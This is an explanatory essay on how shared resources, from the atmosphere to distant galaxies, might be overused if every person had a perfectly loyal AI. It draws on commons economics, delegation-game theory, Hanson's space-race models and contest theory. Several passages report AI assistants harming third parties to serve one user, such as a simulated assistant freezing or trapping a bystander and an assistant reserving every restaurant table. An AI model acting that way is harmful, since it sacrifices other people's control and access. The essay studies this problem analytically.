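# The tragedy of the commons when each person directs their own AI, from the atmosphere to the stars

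## Shared resources and AIs that each serve one person

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource by people who each get the full benefit of their own use but bear only a fraction of the harm it causes. Economists worked out the idea for fisheries in the 1950s, and it has since become a standard explanation for depleted fish stocks, bare pastures and a warming atmosphere. It also bears on artificial intelligence (AI). Much AI safety research aims at alignment, meaning AI systems that reliably do what the people they work for want. If this research succeeded and everyone on Earth had a capable AI that pursued their goals, they would all still breathe the same air, and their AIs would put satellites into the same orbits and send spacecraft towards the same stars. Writers on AI disagree widely about whether people would then overuse what they share, and about how much they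 would lose by it.

### An AI for each person

An AI's principal is the person it acts for. An individually directed AI serves the goals of one principal, not goals that everybody shares. In the arrangement discussed here, nobody sets goals for the group as a whole. Each AI helps its principal think through what they want, then acts on the principal's reflected goals, which are what that person would want after careful thought.

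Christiano (2021), in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, describes such an arrangement through Alice and Bob, two rivals who need time to work out what they value. Rivalry interferes with this because it pushes people to become whoever can win a fight and to adopt whichever ideas spread best. Alice and Bob could stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt both their military conflict and any economic development that might later put one of them ahead. Christiano's alternative is to let their AIs compete for them. The AIs make money, fight wars and keep Alice and Bob safe while the two deliberate. Once Alice knows what she wants, she tells her AI to use the influence it has gathered to pursue it. If the AIs shield their principals well enough, the contest will have little effect on the conclusions Alice reaches, though it may still considerably affect the air she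 breathes.

Reflection can also fail by itself. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai guessed that the future would lose more than half of its potential value to bad deliberation, for instance because people ask their AIs to lock in beliefs that somebody talked them into. Christiano guessed about a fifth. That loss is separate from the commons problem, which could remain even if every principal reflected perfectly.

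Meta now promotes something close to this arrangement. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to bring everyone an AI of more than human ability that helps them achieve their own goals. His 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, rejects the idea of a single benevolent superintelligence because people's values conflict, so any single system would have to put some people's values above others'. Zuckerberg relies on a balance of power for safety. He argues that a person who had the only superintelligent lawyer would win cases they ought to lose, but he expects the courts to be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. Reactions to the essay were divided but leaned towards suspicion, according to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg's 'personal superintelligence' pitch lands as a Rorschach test*. Less capable AI agents already act for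 growing numbers of people, as Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari note in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026).

### What makes a resource a commons

Economists sort goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, which is true of a fish but not of a weather forecast. It is excludable if its owner can easily keep other people from using it. Both properties come in degrees. A loaf of bread has both, which makes it a private good, while national defence has neither and is a public good. A half-empty theatre is excludable but not rival, because it can turn people away at the door even though one more spectator would leave no less for the others. Groundwater, fisheries and the atmosphere are commons because they are rival and it is hard to keep people from using them.

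None of this determines who owns the resource. A commons can belong to a state, a company or a village, or it can have no owner. A commons is open access if nobody owns it and no rule protects it.

Overuse of a commons creates an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. A driver gets the whole benefit of a trip but breathes only a little of the exhaust. To predict what people do when their choices affect each other, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example, police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets the heaviest sentence. If both inform, both serve long terms. Each does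 better by informing whatever the other does, so both inform, and both spend longer in prison than if they had stayed silent. *Social Impact*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on AI, describes the tragedy of the commons as the prisoner's dilemma with many players.

### Gordon's fishery and Hardin's pasture

In 1951 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. The fishermen were poor, and the catch had not risen for years even though the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. Gordon developed a theory from this observation in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). He wrote that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent", where rent is the value of the catch minus all the costs of catching it.

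Suppose a fishing boat costs 10 a day to run and, with *n* boats at sea, each brings home fish worth 30 − *n*, because every extra boat leaves fewer fish for the rest. Ten boats earn 20 each and clear 10 each, for a total profit of 100, the most this fishery can make. An eleventh boat would earn 19 and clear 9, so its owner sends it out. But it also reduces the earnings of each of the other ten boats by 1, so the fishery's total profit falls to 99. The owner has no reason to count the loss to the others. More boats follow for the same reason until there are twenty, each earning 10 and spending 10. Together they land exactly as much fish as the ten did, at twice the cost, and make no profit.

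Restraint by one owner does not help, because newcomers take what that owner leaves. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, cites a 1919 report on Alaskan salmon in which two US government biologists made this point. Whatever a canner spares for spawning, they wrote, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans". Karpoff adds that two fishers are enough to start the waste, since they will spend money to reach the best spot first. The waste is complete only if all fishers are alike, because part of the value survives when some have lower costs than others.

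The biologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 with an essay in *Science*, "The Tragedy of the Commons". He asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the proceeds but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so it makes sense for him to keep adding more. Every herdsman reasons this way, and Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". The pasture stood for the Earth and the cattle for its growing population, and Hardin called on people to give up the freedom to have as many children as they like.

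Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that a lecturer named Lloyd had made Hardin's argument in the 1830s, as Hardin acknowledged, and that Hardin does not mention Gordon or Anthony Scott, the two economists who usually get credit for the modern theory. Hardin and Gordon also describe different harms. In Hardin's pasture, the grass runs out. Gordon's fishery can lose all its value while the sea is still full of fish, because the fishermen use up that value in competing for it. This second kind of loss matters for the reachable universe, the part of the cosmos that a spacecraft leaving now could ever get to, because a race for unowned matter there might use up much of what the competitors hope to gain.

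### Ostrom's correction

Real herdsmen often talk to one another, make rules and keep watch on the pasture, but Hardin's do none of this. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, complained that economists had reduced common property to the maxim that everybody's property is nobody's property, even though common-property institutions had helped people manage resources since prehistory. A village that jointly owns a forest and limits who may cut wood there has a commons without open access.

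The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009, and her group read more than 500 case studies to find those that recorded the users, their rules and the state of the resource in enough detail to compare. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had rules about who could fish where and how much they could take, and the other 11 had no organisation. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. The group found no case in which users held an agreement together by threatening to abandon it for good after a single breach, as theorists had supposed they might. Lasting systems relied instead on monitoring and modest penalties.

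Hardin's prediction did hold under some conditions. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker built a laboratory game on Gordon's model, in which eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool. Each player's share of the pool's return was proportional to the tokens they put in, and the return per token fell as the total rose. The group would have earned the most with 36 tokens in the pool. The Nash equilibrium was 64, and players who could not communicate put in even more. When the experimenters let them talk, they put in fewer tokens and earned more, although their promises were not binding.

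Ostrom looked for specific rules that separated success from failure and found none that worked everywhere. What long-lived systems had in common was more general, and *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* sets it out in short form. The eight principles are, in substance:

1. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group with a right to use it.
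2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users must contribute is in proportion to what they get.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Disputes have a quick and cheap place of settlement.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
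8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, organisation comes in nested layers, from local to general.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than 100 studies that tested these principles and found that two-thirds supported them. Most of the evidence comes from small and medium-sized fisheries, forests and canals, where users can see one another. Ostrom counted the global atmosphere as the same type of resource, but eight billion people cannot monitor each other the way irrigators along a canal can.

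### A thousand people and one tempting action

Poole and Mackworth illustrate the problem with a hundred people who choose between driving and walking. A version with a thousand shows more sharply what a personal AI would advise. Each person can take an action that is worth 10 to them and does 100 of damage, which spreads equally over all thousand. The person who acts therefore bears 0.1 of the damage and comes out 9.9 ahead. The other 999 together lose 99.9. One person's outcome depends on how many others act:

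| Others who act | Result if you act | Result if you hold back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 0 |
| 499 | −40 | −49.9 |
| All 999 | −90 | −99.9 |

Acting is better by 9.9 in every row. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to act, which leaves everyone at −90 when they could all have stayed at zero.

Suppose each of the thousand people has an AI that serves its principal perfectly and counts only that principal's gains. Each AI recommends the action, even if it foresees that the other 999 AIs will do the same and that its principal will finish at −90, because holding back alone would leave the principal at −99.9. Better forecasting does not change the advice, and neither does more intelligence unless the AIs use it to change the game, for instance by reaching an enforceable agreement.

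The result depends on the size of the group and on the principals caring only about themselves. Among five people, the actor's own share of the damage would be 20, twice the gain, so nobody would act. The actor comes out ahead only when the group has more than ten people, and in a population of billions the actor's own share is almost zero. A principal who gave a stranger's loss even a tenth of the weight of their own would hold back, because a tenth of the others' total loss of 99.9 is slightly more than the actor's net gain of 9.9. An AI that served this principal faithfully would advise against the action.

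Poole and Mackworth propose a tax equal to the harm each person does to the others. In the example the tax would be 99.9 units, so nobody would act. But people would first have to agree to the tax, and someone would have to estimate damage that may occur far away or long in the future. Zuckerberg's courtroom is an easier case because the injured party is present and has an advocate. In the example, each action harms each bystander by only a tenth of a unit, which is hardly enough to justify a lawsuit.

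### The main positions

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) holds that aligning each AI individually does not guarantee that the group will behave well. On this view, the overuse of shared resources continues even if each AI is aligned.

A race to claim unowned stars and galaxies would be ruinous, because competitors would burn most of the resources they reached in order to arrive first.

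Physics limits what a competitor can gain by burning more resources, so a race would leave nearly all of them intact.

*The AIs would bargain.* Christiano, for one, expects strong global coordination before anyone settles space.

Conflict would cause greater losses than speed would. So would people leaving it to others to pay for goods that many of them value on moral grounds.

Some writers think that patient, careful and reflective people can keep their share of resources and influence, while others expect them to lose it to people who want only to expand.

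People who think somebody must make rules disagree about whether limited agreements would be enough or the world needs a single authority that nobody can challenge.

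## The case that aligning each AI with its user leaves the overuse in place

An AI that faithfully serves one person also adopts that person's attitude to everyone else. If Alice does not mind that her deliveries clog the neighbours' street, a perfectly loyal AI has no reason to limit them, and it will order more whenever she gains by it. The argument that alignment leaves the commons problem in place rests on this point and two further claims, that AI makes selfish use easier and that careful reflection could leave people wanting more.

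### Loyalty carries indifference over

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct from social alignment. A directly aligned AI pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on others. A socially aligned AI pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man named Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It works, and political polarisation rises sharply. Mark finds out and changes nothing. Since the system already does what Mark wants, aligning it more closely with him would help nobody else. A directly aligned AI gives other people's interests the same weight as its operator does, and most operators give them some weight, but less than they give their own.

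An assistant can cause this harm without ill will. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid. The assistant could move boxes out of the way and was trained only to help the user. The paper measures how far the bystander's own moves determined what happened to it next, compared with a grid on which the assistant acted at random. Across 400 random layouts, the bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of cases, depending on what the assistant could do and how it helped. The 96% came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three time steps. In one of the layouts where this assistant did the most damage, it froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. In another layout, the bystander started trapped behind a box in a corner, and an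 assistant left it there because the user never needed to go there.

An assistant that valued the user's and the bystander's control equally treated bystanders much better but left the user significantly worse off. The bystanders had no AI of their own and never changed tactics, so the experiment shows how an AI's loyalty to one person can harm another, but not how much harm would remain if everyone had a capable AI.

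### When effort no longer limits use

Some shared resources survive because overusing them is tedious. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, lets its user choose later and cancels the rest. Few people would go to that trouble themselves, so restaurants have had little need for a rule against it. If everyone's assistant did it, the restaurants would all look full while many tables stood empty. Speed also makes overuse harder to regulate. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that AI can make changes in days that might take an organisation months, so whoever manages a resource is left writing rules for behaviour that has already changed.

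Something similar has happened to the volunteers who check submissions to arXiv, a free online repository of scientific papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators held back only the few people who were well above it. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. AI tools helped drive the second doubling. In October 2026 arXiv introduced a new limit on how often anyone may submit papers, as a stopgap. It could do so because it controls what it accepts, whereas nobody has that kind of control over access to the atmosphere.

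Restraint by some users may not help either. If five of the twenty owners in the previous section's fishery stayed in port, each remaining boat would make a profit of 5 a day, and newcomers would soon take the empty places, sooner still if their AIs were watching for such openings. A person who stops polluting usually does reduce the total, but almost all of the benefit goes to others, and a loyal AI counts that benefit only as far as its user cares about those people.

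### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this mathematically. In a delegation game, each of several principals has one agent, an AI that acts for them. Only the agents make moves. Each outcome has a score for every agent, based on the goals that agent actually pursues, and a score for every principal. If an agent pursues the wrong goals, or the right ones badly, its principal has a control problem. If all the agents do exactly what their principals want and the principals still do worse than they could have, there is a cooperation problem.

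Their example has two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a coast road. The motorway is better, but each road is worse when both cars are on it. If each passenger's preferences match the car's, the scores for one passenger are as follows:

| | Other car takes the motorway | Other car takes the coast road |
|---|---|---|
| Your car takes the motorway | 3 | 6 |
| Your car takes the coast road | 2 | 0 |

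The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the coast road, each passenger would average 4.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose two people get 99 each if both hold back and 1 each if both grab. If only one grabs, that person gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Each person does better by grabbing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Sourbut and colleagues proved that a game's only Nash equilibrium can waste an arbitrarily large share of the possible welfare, even when every agent is perfectly aligned and never makes a mistake.

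What remains is the agents' collective capability, *C*. It measures how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best available outcome the agents manage to close, whether through promises, norms or institutions. It runs from 0, where they close none of it, to 1, where they close it all. If the agents are perfectly aligned, individually competent and use the same scale of welfare as their principals, a simplified form of the main theorem is

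loss ≤ (1 − *C*) × (*W*<sub>best</sub> − *W*<sub>equilibrium</sub>)

where *W* is the principals' average welfare. In the example with the cars, *W*<sub>best</sub> is 4 and *W*<sub>equilibrium</sub> is 3, so agents with no ability to cooperate lose 1. Alignment cannot reduce this loss, because the formula already assumes that alignment is perfect. Cooperation alone would not be enough either, since agents with the wrong goals could cooperate flawlessly on something their principals do not want. Even aligned agents that cooperate fully may favour some principals over others if they measure people's gains on different scales.

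The theorem shows that a near-total loss is possible, but not that it is common. In simulated games with about ten outcomes, alignment made more difference to the principals than capability did, because coordination is easy in games that small. Experiments have not settled the matter either, so for now the case rests mainly on theory. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites studies of groups of aligned agents, but notes that the studies define alignment differently and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

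### What reflection does to demand

So far the principals' goals have been fixed. But AIs also help people work out what they want, and people might conclude that they want less. Once they have enough food, space and medical care, more adds little to their physical comfort. But a moral or creative project may have no such limit. Someone who thinks it good that a happy person exists may think two happy people twice as good, and a galaxy could hold a great many people.

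Two utility functions show the difference. Suppose two people each start with one star, and a galaxy holds 100 billion. If *s* is the number of stars a person controls, the first person's utility is ln *s*, the natural logarithm, so each further star adds less than the last. The second person's utility is linear, equal to *s*, so every star is worth the same.

| | Logarithmic person | Linear person |
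|---|---|---|
| Value of the first galaxy | 25.3 | 100 billion |
| Value added by the second | 0.7 | 100 billion |
| Greatest risk of falling back to one star that they would accept to get the second | 2.7% | Just under 50% |

The two columns use different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The second galaxy is worth as much as the first to the linear person, but less than 3% as much to the logarithmic person. The logarithmic person would still prefer two galaxies to one, since the curve never becomes completely flat, but would not risk or give up much to get the second.

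Most people probably have wants of both kinds. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, gives an example in which people get √*x* units of value from spending *x* dollars on basics and 0.025 units from each dollar they spend on simulated copies of themselves. Once someone has spent $400 on basics, another dollar of basics adds less than 0.025 units, so the rest of their money goes to copies. A person with $10,000 therefore spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies, and a dictator with $100 trillion still spends only $400 on basics. As people get richer, nearly all their spending goes to the want for which the value of an extra dollar falls most slowly.

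People may also want ever more resources for reasons that aren't moral. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill mention people who might want ever more shrines to themselves, or more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. MacAskill's summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds people who collect galaxies like stamps. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it plausible that reflection with a superintelligent AI would make linear views, on which value rises in proportion to resources, much more common. They also doubt that wealth by itself makes people generous. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be some $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion. These figures describe people who have not reflected with an AI's help, so they are weak evidence about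 people who have.

Demand could exceed supply even if only some people had linear preferences. If 999 people in a thousand were content with one planet each, the other person's AI could still put every remaining star to use.

### Why unselfish people would still compete

Unselfish people can still want the same resources. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* discusses deep ecologists, who value wild nature for its own sake, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals. A forest full of predators and prey pleases deep ecologists but appals animal welfarists. One compromise the essay suggests is that ecologists who mainly love the spectacle of wildlife might accept lifelike robots that feel no pain. Some ecologists would still insist on real animals.

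Whether two people compete for a resource depends on how much each values what the other would do with it. Suppose a galaxy is worth 1 to Alice if she uses it and *w* if Bob does, and she can reach it before him by burning a fraction *c* of it. She gets 1 − *c* if she races and *w* if she lets him have it, so she does better by racing whenever *c* is less than 1 − *w*. If Alice and Bob share the same ideal, *w* is 1 and she has no reason to race. If she sees no value in his plans, *w* is 0 and she would burn almost the whole galaxy to keep it from him, just as a selfish collector would. At *w* = 0.9 she would burn up to a tenth. How much a racer could actually burn depends on physics.

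Similar ideals may not be enough to prevent overuse. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but follow different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more in common with Bob but could probably strike a better bargain with Claudia, because no act of worship serves both gods. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk in which two people leave the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing brings them back together. People's views might converge as they learn more facts, since many moral disagreements rest on factual ones, or if there is a moral truth that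 every careful thinker could find. Moorhouse and MacAskill take both possibilities seriously but do not expect them to bring most people to the same view.

### Would reflection make people fair?

People might instead conclude on reflection that they should take no more than a fair share, and their loyal AIs would then hold back. This objection is powerful when harm spreads thinly over many people, as it does through the atmosphere, because moderate concern for others could then greatly reduce overuse. Among the previous section's thousand people, giving a stranger's loss a tenth of the weight of one's own was enough. Moderate concern could do little in a contest over a galaxy, where Alice's gain is roughly Bob's loss, because she would have to care about his projects nearly as much as her own before she held back.

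Alice could accept a principle of fair division and leave Bob his galaxy even if she thought he would waste it. But people would have to agree on the same principle, and dividing equally per person, by need, or by who arrives first would give very different results. Hammond and colleagues warn that parties who make incompatible demands on a resource may end up in conflict even when there are several reasonable ways to split it.

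People may also decline to reflect, or ignore the conclusions they reach. Forethought suspects that many people today would call such reflection senseless, or see their idealised selves as alien and undesirable. Those who reflect and choose restraint leave more for those who do not, and may fall behind them while reflecting.

### Firms and states have AIs too

Another objection is that the focus should be on companies and governments rather than individuals, because they already use most shared resources on a larger scale than any person does. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, considers what would happen if every person, firm and state had a loyal AI. Kulveit thinks personal AIs would help a little but would not stop gradual disempowerment, the feared bit-by-bit loss of human control over the world as AI spreads.

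Firms and states can pay for more computing power, so their AIs would probably be more capable than those of individuals. A person who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit it, because both sides rely on human brains, but a cheap personal AI would probably lose to the best system the company could buy. Giving everyone equally capable AIs would not remove the imbalance. A company's AIs can share information and work towards one goal, while the AIs of a million individuals serve different goals and face their own collective action problem. Large companies coordinate poorly today partly because their thinking is spread across many people, and AI would help them with this more than it would help the public.

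Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. The argument depends on how unequal intelligence affects bargaining, and Kulveit says no theory of this exists yet. Kulveit's group tried to study it by having AIs negotiate with each other, but had to scale the work down to almost nothing for lack of money.

Whether larger principals would reduce the overuse of shared resources depends on whose losses they count. In the earlier example of a thousand people, an action worth 10 to whoever takes it does 100 of damage, spread evenly. A state that represents 200 of them and cares about them all counts 20 of damage against a gain of 10, so it holds back. A firm that cares only about its ten owners counts 1 of damage and goes ahead. If a few states made the decisions, they might therefore overuse the atmosphere less than individuals would, provided that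 they really served their citizens, but powerful firms with few owners would not reduce the overuse in this way.

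## The case that a race into space would waste most of what it reaches

There are two arguments that rivals like Alice and Bob would waste most of what they reach if neither sees any value in the other's plans. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argues from natural selection that, over many generations, settlers who put everything into moving faster leave all the others behind. Wei Dai argues from self-interest that players who make no mistakes will burn much of what they own to win a larger share of what nobody owns yet.

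### Seeds and oases

Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no trace of aliens. Some scientists had argued that life fills every niche it can, while others had argued that only peaceful and stable civilisations last long enough to travel between stars. He thought both views rested on intuition, so he built an economic model, which applies equally to humanity's descendants.

In the model, space is a desert with a few oases, such as stars, that hold nearly everything useful. A seed is a probe that lands at an oasis, builds a colony from what it finds there and launches more seeds at oases further out. Whoever sent the first seed to land at an empty oasis owns it, because nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis that no seed has reached.

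Distance makes such claims hard to enforce. Suppose Alice claims a star 100 light years away, and Bob secretly sends a seed there at nine-tenths of the speed of light. The seed lands after 111 years, and the light from the landing takes another 100 years to reach Alice. If she then sends a craft at the same speed to evict Bob's colony, the colony will be 211 years old when the craft arrives.

Governments have run similar races on Earth. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, the United States transferred 270 million acres of public land to private owners, and economists associate the act with settlers wasting wealth in the rush to claim land.

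Hanson also assumed that technology has stopped improving and that a seed can try to land only once. In his model, settlers want different things, or come to over time, and each colony acts as it likes. The expansion has also gone on long enough for the fastest strategies to dominate its leading edge.

### Why one seed survives

The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next region is

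*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where

- *R* is what the colony has gathered by the time it launches, minus the fixed cost of the launching equipment;
- *C* is the cost of launching one more seed, so *R*/*C* is the number of seeds it launches;
- *A* is the number of seeds it has to launch for one, on average, to survive the trip.

Suppose a seed costs 10 units, every trip covers 50 light years at half the speed of light, and one seed in 50 survives it. Three families of settlers differ only in how long they stay at an oasis before they launch:

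| | Patient | Hasty | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years at the oasis | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Resources gathered (*R*) | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Seeds launched (*R*/*C*) | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Seeds that survive (*G*) | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Years per generation, with the flight | 200 | 160 | 150 |
| Light years gained per year | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The patient family would double in number every generation if it always found empty oases, while the hasty family stays the same size. But after 10,000 years the hasty family is 3,125 light years from home and the patient family is 2,500, so the patient settlers increasingly arrive at stars that already have owners. The reckless family moves fastest but shrinks by a fifth each generation, so only about a tenth of it remains after ten generations.

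Hanson argues that no front with *G* above 1 can last. Some colonies there could launch a little sooner or aim a little further, accept fewer survivors and still grow in number. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front, until others outran them in the same way. This would continue until *G* fell to 1, the only stable value, because a family with *G* below 1 dies out. On average, one seed from each oasis would then found a new colony, and the rest would be lost.

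As in Gordon's fishery, competition uses up the whole gain. Settlers at the front keep hurrying until a colony gathers only enough to replace itself, which leaves nothing for whatever else their principals wanted from the stars.

Such settlers would devote enormous resources to making their seeds tougher. If the danger per light year is constant and one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip, a seed twice as tough survives one time in a million, so it is worth a million plain ones. While a colony is still growing fast, however, it gains more by waiting than by launching, so even the fastest settlers stay until growth begins to slow. Hanson inferred that people who followed this strategy would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth, which has long been accelerating, slowed down.

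### What the front leaves behind

The model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* predicts that a race into space would leave large regions full of unused resources. Settlers who want to keep up with the front pass over every resource that would grow their colony at less than a certain rate. They might use an asteroid with the right elements and plenty of starlight, but they probably wouldn't collect most of a star's light or extract much of its mass, because such projects would take too long to benefit the colony. They would also miss some oases altogether. Hanson compared the front to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched".

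This gave Hanson a possible answer to the puzzle about aliens. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. Aliens who had settled here for good would presumably use more than that. Aliens in a race might have come through long ago, taken whatever was quick to use and hurried on. They would have left evidence, such as the wrecks of failed seeds and a local shortage of resources that support rapid growth, but nobody had looked for it carefully when he wrote.

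Wei Dai suggested another reason why much might survive. If regions compete only where they meet, they will concentrate their resources on the borders and may leave their interiors relatively untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said it would take a model to find out.

A race could therefore waste resources either by burning them or by leaving them idle. Hanson did not estimate how much of a galaxy would be lost in each way. If only a thousandth of it could be used quickly, the settlers would burn very little, and nearly all of the loss would come from leaving resources idle. That loss is easier to undo, because more patient people could follow the front at a lower speed and live on what it had passed over. Hanson called this possibility perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis. The followers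 would reach less of the universe, though. Settlers who started from the same place at 79% of the speed would cover about half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49.

### The frontier in a million years

Ten years later, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) described what life at the front might be like a million years from now. The settlers are rapacious because they strip an oasis without caring what happens to it after their seeds have left. They are hardscrapple, meaning tough and without luxuries, because anyone who uses resources for comfort falls behind. They have the best technology that physics allows, but their lives are about as hard as those of most wild animals. Hanson thought they could still find value and happiness in such lives, so the resources used in the race would not be a complete loss to someone who cares about the settlers.

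The essay also gives a more hopeful account of the regions behind the front. A family can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few settlers behind for good. These settlers would develop an oasis and send seeds to deserted ones nearby, and before long the whole region would be full of life. Latecomers could not easily push them out, because defending even a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources than invading it.

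Those regions would then belong to descendants of the people who had been at the front, in proportion to the number of oases where each family had left settlers. Competition weakly discourages leaving anybody behind, so Hanson expected the behaviour of those who stayed to be somewhat arbitrary. In this version, most of the matter survives and somebody uses it, but a principal who declined to race has little say in how.

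To prevent the race, people would have to agree on restraint early. While the economy around Earth is growing fast, a later and richer expedition can overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows and everyone has the same technology, a later expedition can no longer catch up. After enough settlers with different aims have left at high speed, no threat or reward from home can reach them in time to influence them. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), a later paper by Hanson and colleagues, argues that the distances and times make large-scale coordination difficult, while competition pushes settlers to expand faster.

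Selection has this effect only if settlers' descendants resemble them, families differ, and there are enough generations. Individually directed AIs would meet the first two conditions unusually well, because a loyal AI passes its principal's goals on to its copies unchanged, and billions of principals have different goals. Hanson thought that, over enough generations, even one or two who wanted to win at any cost would suffice.

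It is less clear that there would be enough generations for selection to work. Hanson assumed that no seed could reliably travel a million light years in one trip, so settlers would advance in many short hops. *Space races* contrasts this with long-range settlement, which involves few generations and gives selection less time. Hanson's forecast was modest. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants.

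### A contest for the second galaxy

Wei Dai's argument does not need any generations. In 2026 Wei Dai described a contest between two players, A and B, who each own half of Galaxy 1. Nobody owns Galaxy 2. Each player burns an amount *c* of their own half to compete for it, and wins a share in proportion to what they burn. A finishes with

*U*<sub>A</sub> = (0.5 − *c*<sub>A</sub>) + *c*<sub>A</sub> / (*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)

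The part in brackets is what A keeps of Galaxy 1, and the fraction is A's share of Galaxy 2.

If both players burned nothing and split Galaxy 2, each would finish with one galaxy's worth. But if B burns nothing, A can win all of Galaxy 2 by burning a tiny amount, and finish with almost 1.5. B has the same incentive, so the peaceful split is not a Nash equilibrium.

To find the equilibrium, consider what A gains from burning slightly more. Each extra unit costs A one unit of Galaxy 1. It raises A's share of Galaxy 2 at the rate *c*<sub>B</sub> / (*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)², which is the derivative of the fraction above. A should keep burning until the gain has fallen to the cost:

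*c*<sub>B</sub> / (*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)² = 1

The players are alike, so in equilibrium both burn the same amount *c*. The condition becomes *c* / (2*c*)² = 1, which simplifies to 1 / (4*c*) = 1, so *c* = 0.25. The table shows A's results when B burns 0.25:

| A burns | A keeps of Galaxy 1 | A wins of Galaxy 2 | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
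| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both players burn half of what they own, so half of Galaxy 1 is gone. They divide Galaxy 2 evenly, as they could have done without burning anything, and each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of 1.

### From two players to billions

Wei Dai's model covers only two players, but there could be billions if everyone had their own AI. The model is a simple case of what economists call a contest, in which people spend resources to win a prize, as in lobbying, lawsuits and wars. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a general solution for any number of equal players, which extends the model directly.

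Let *n* players each own 1/*n* of Galaxy 1. If each player burns *c*, any one player's rivals burn (*n* − 1)*c*, and all the players together burn *nc*. The equilibrium condition is now (*n* − 1)*c* / (*nc*)² = 1, so each player burns (*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they burn (*n* − 1)/*n* of Galaxy 1.

| Players | Each burns (galaxies) | Burned of Galaxy 1 | Left of both galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
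| 2 | 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 90% | 55% |
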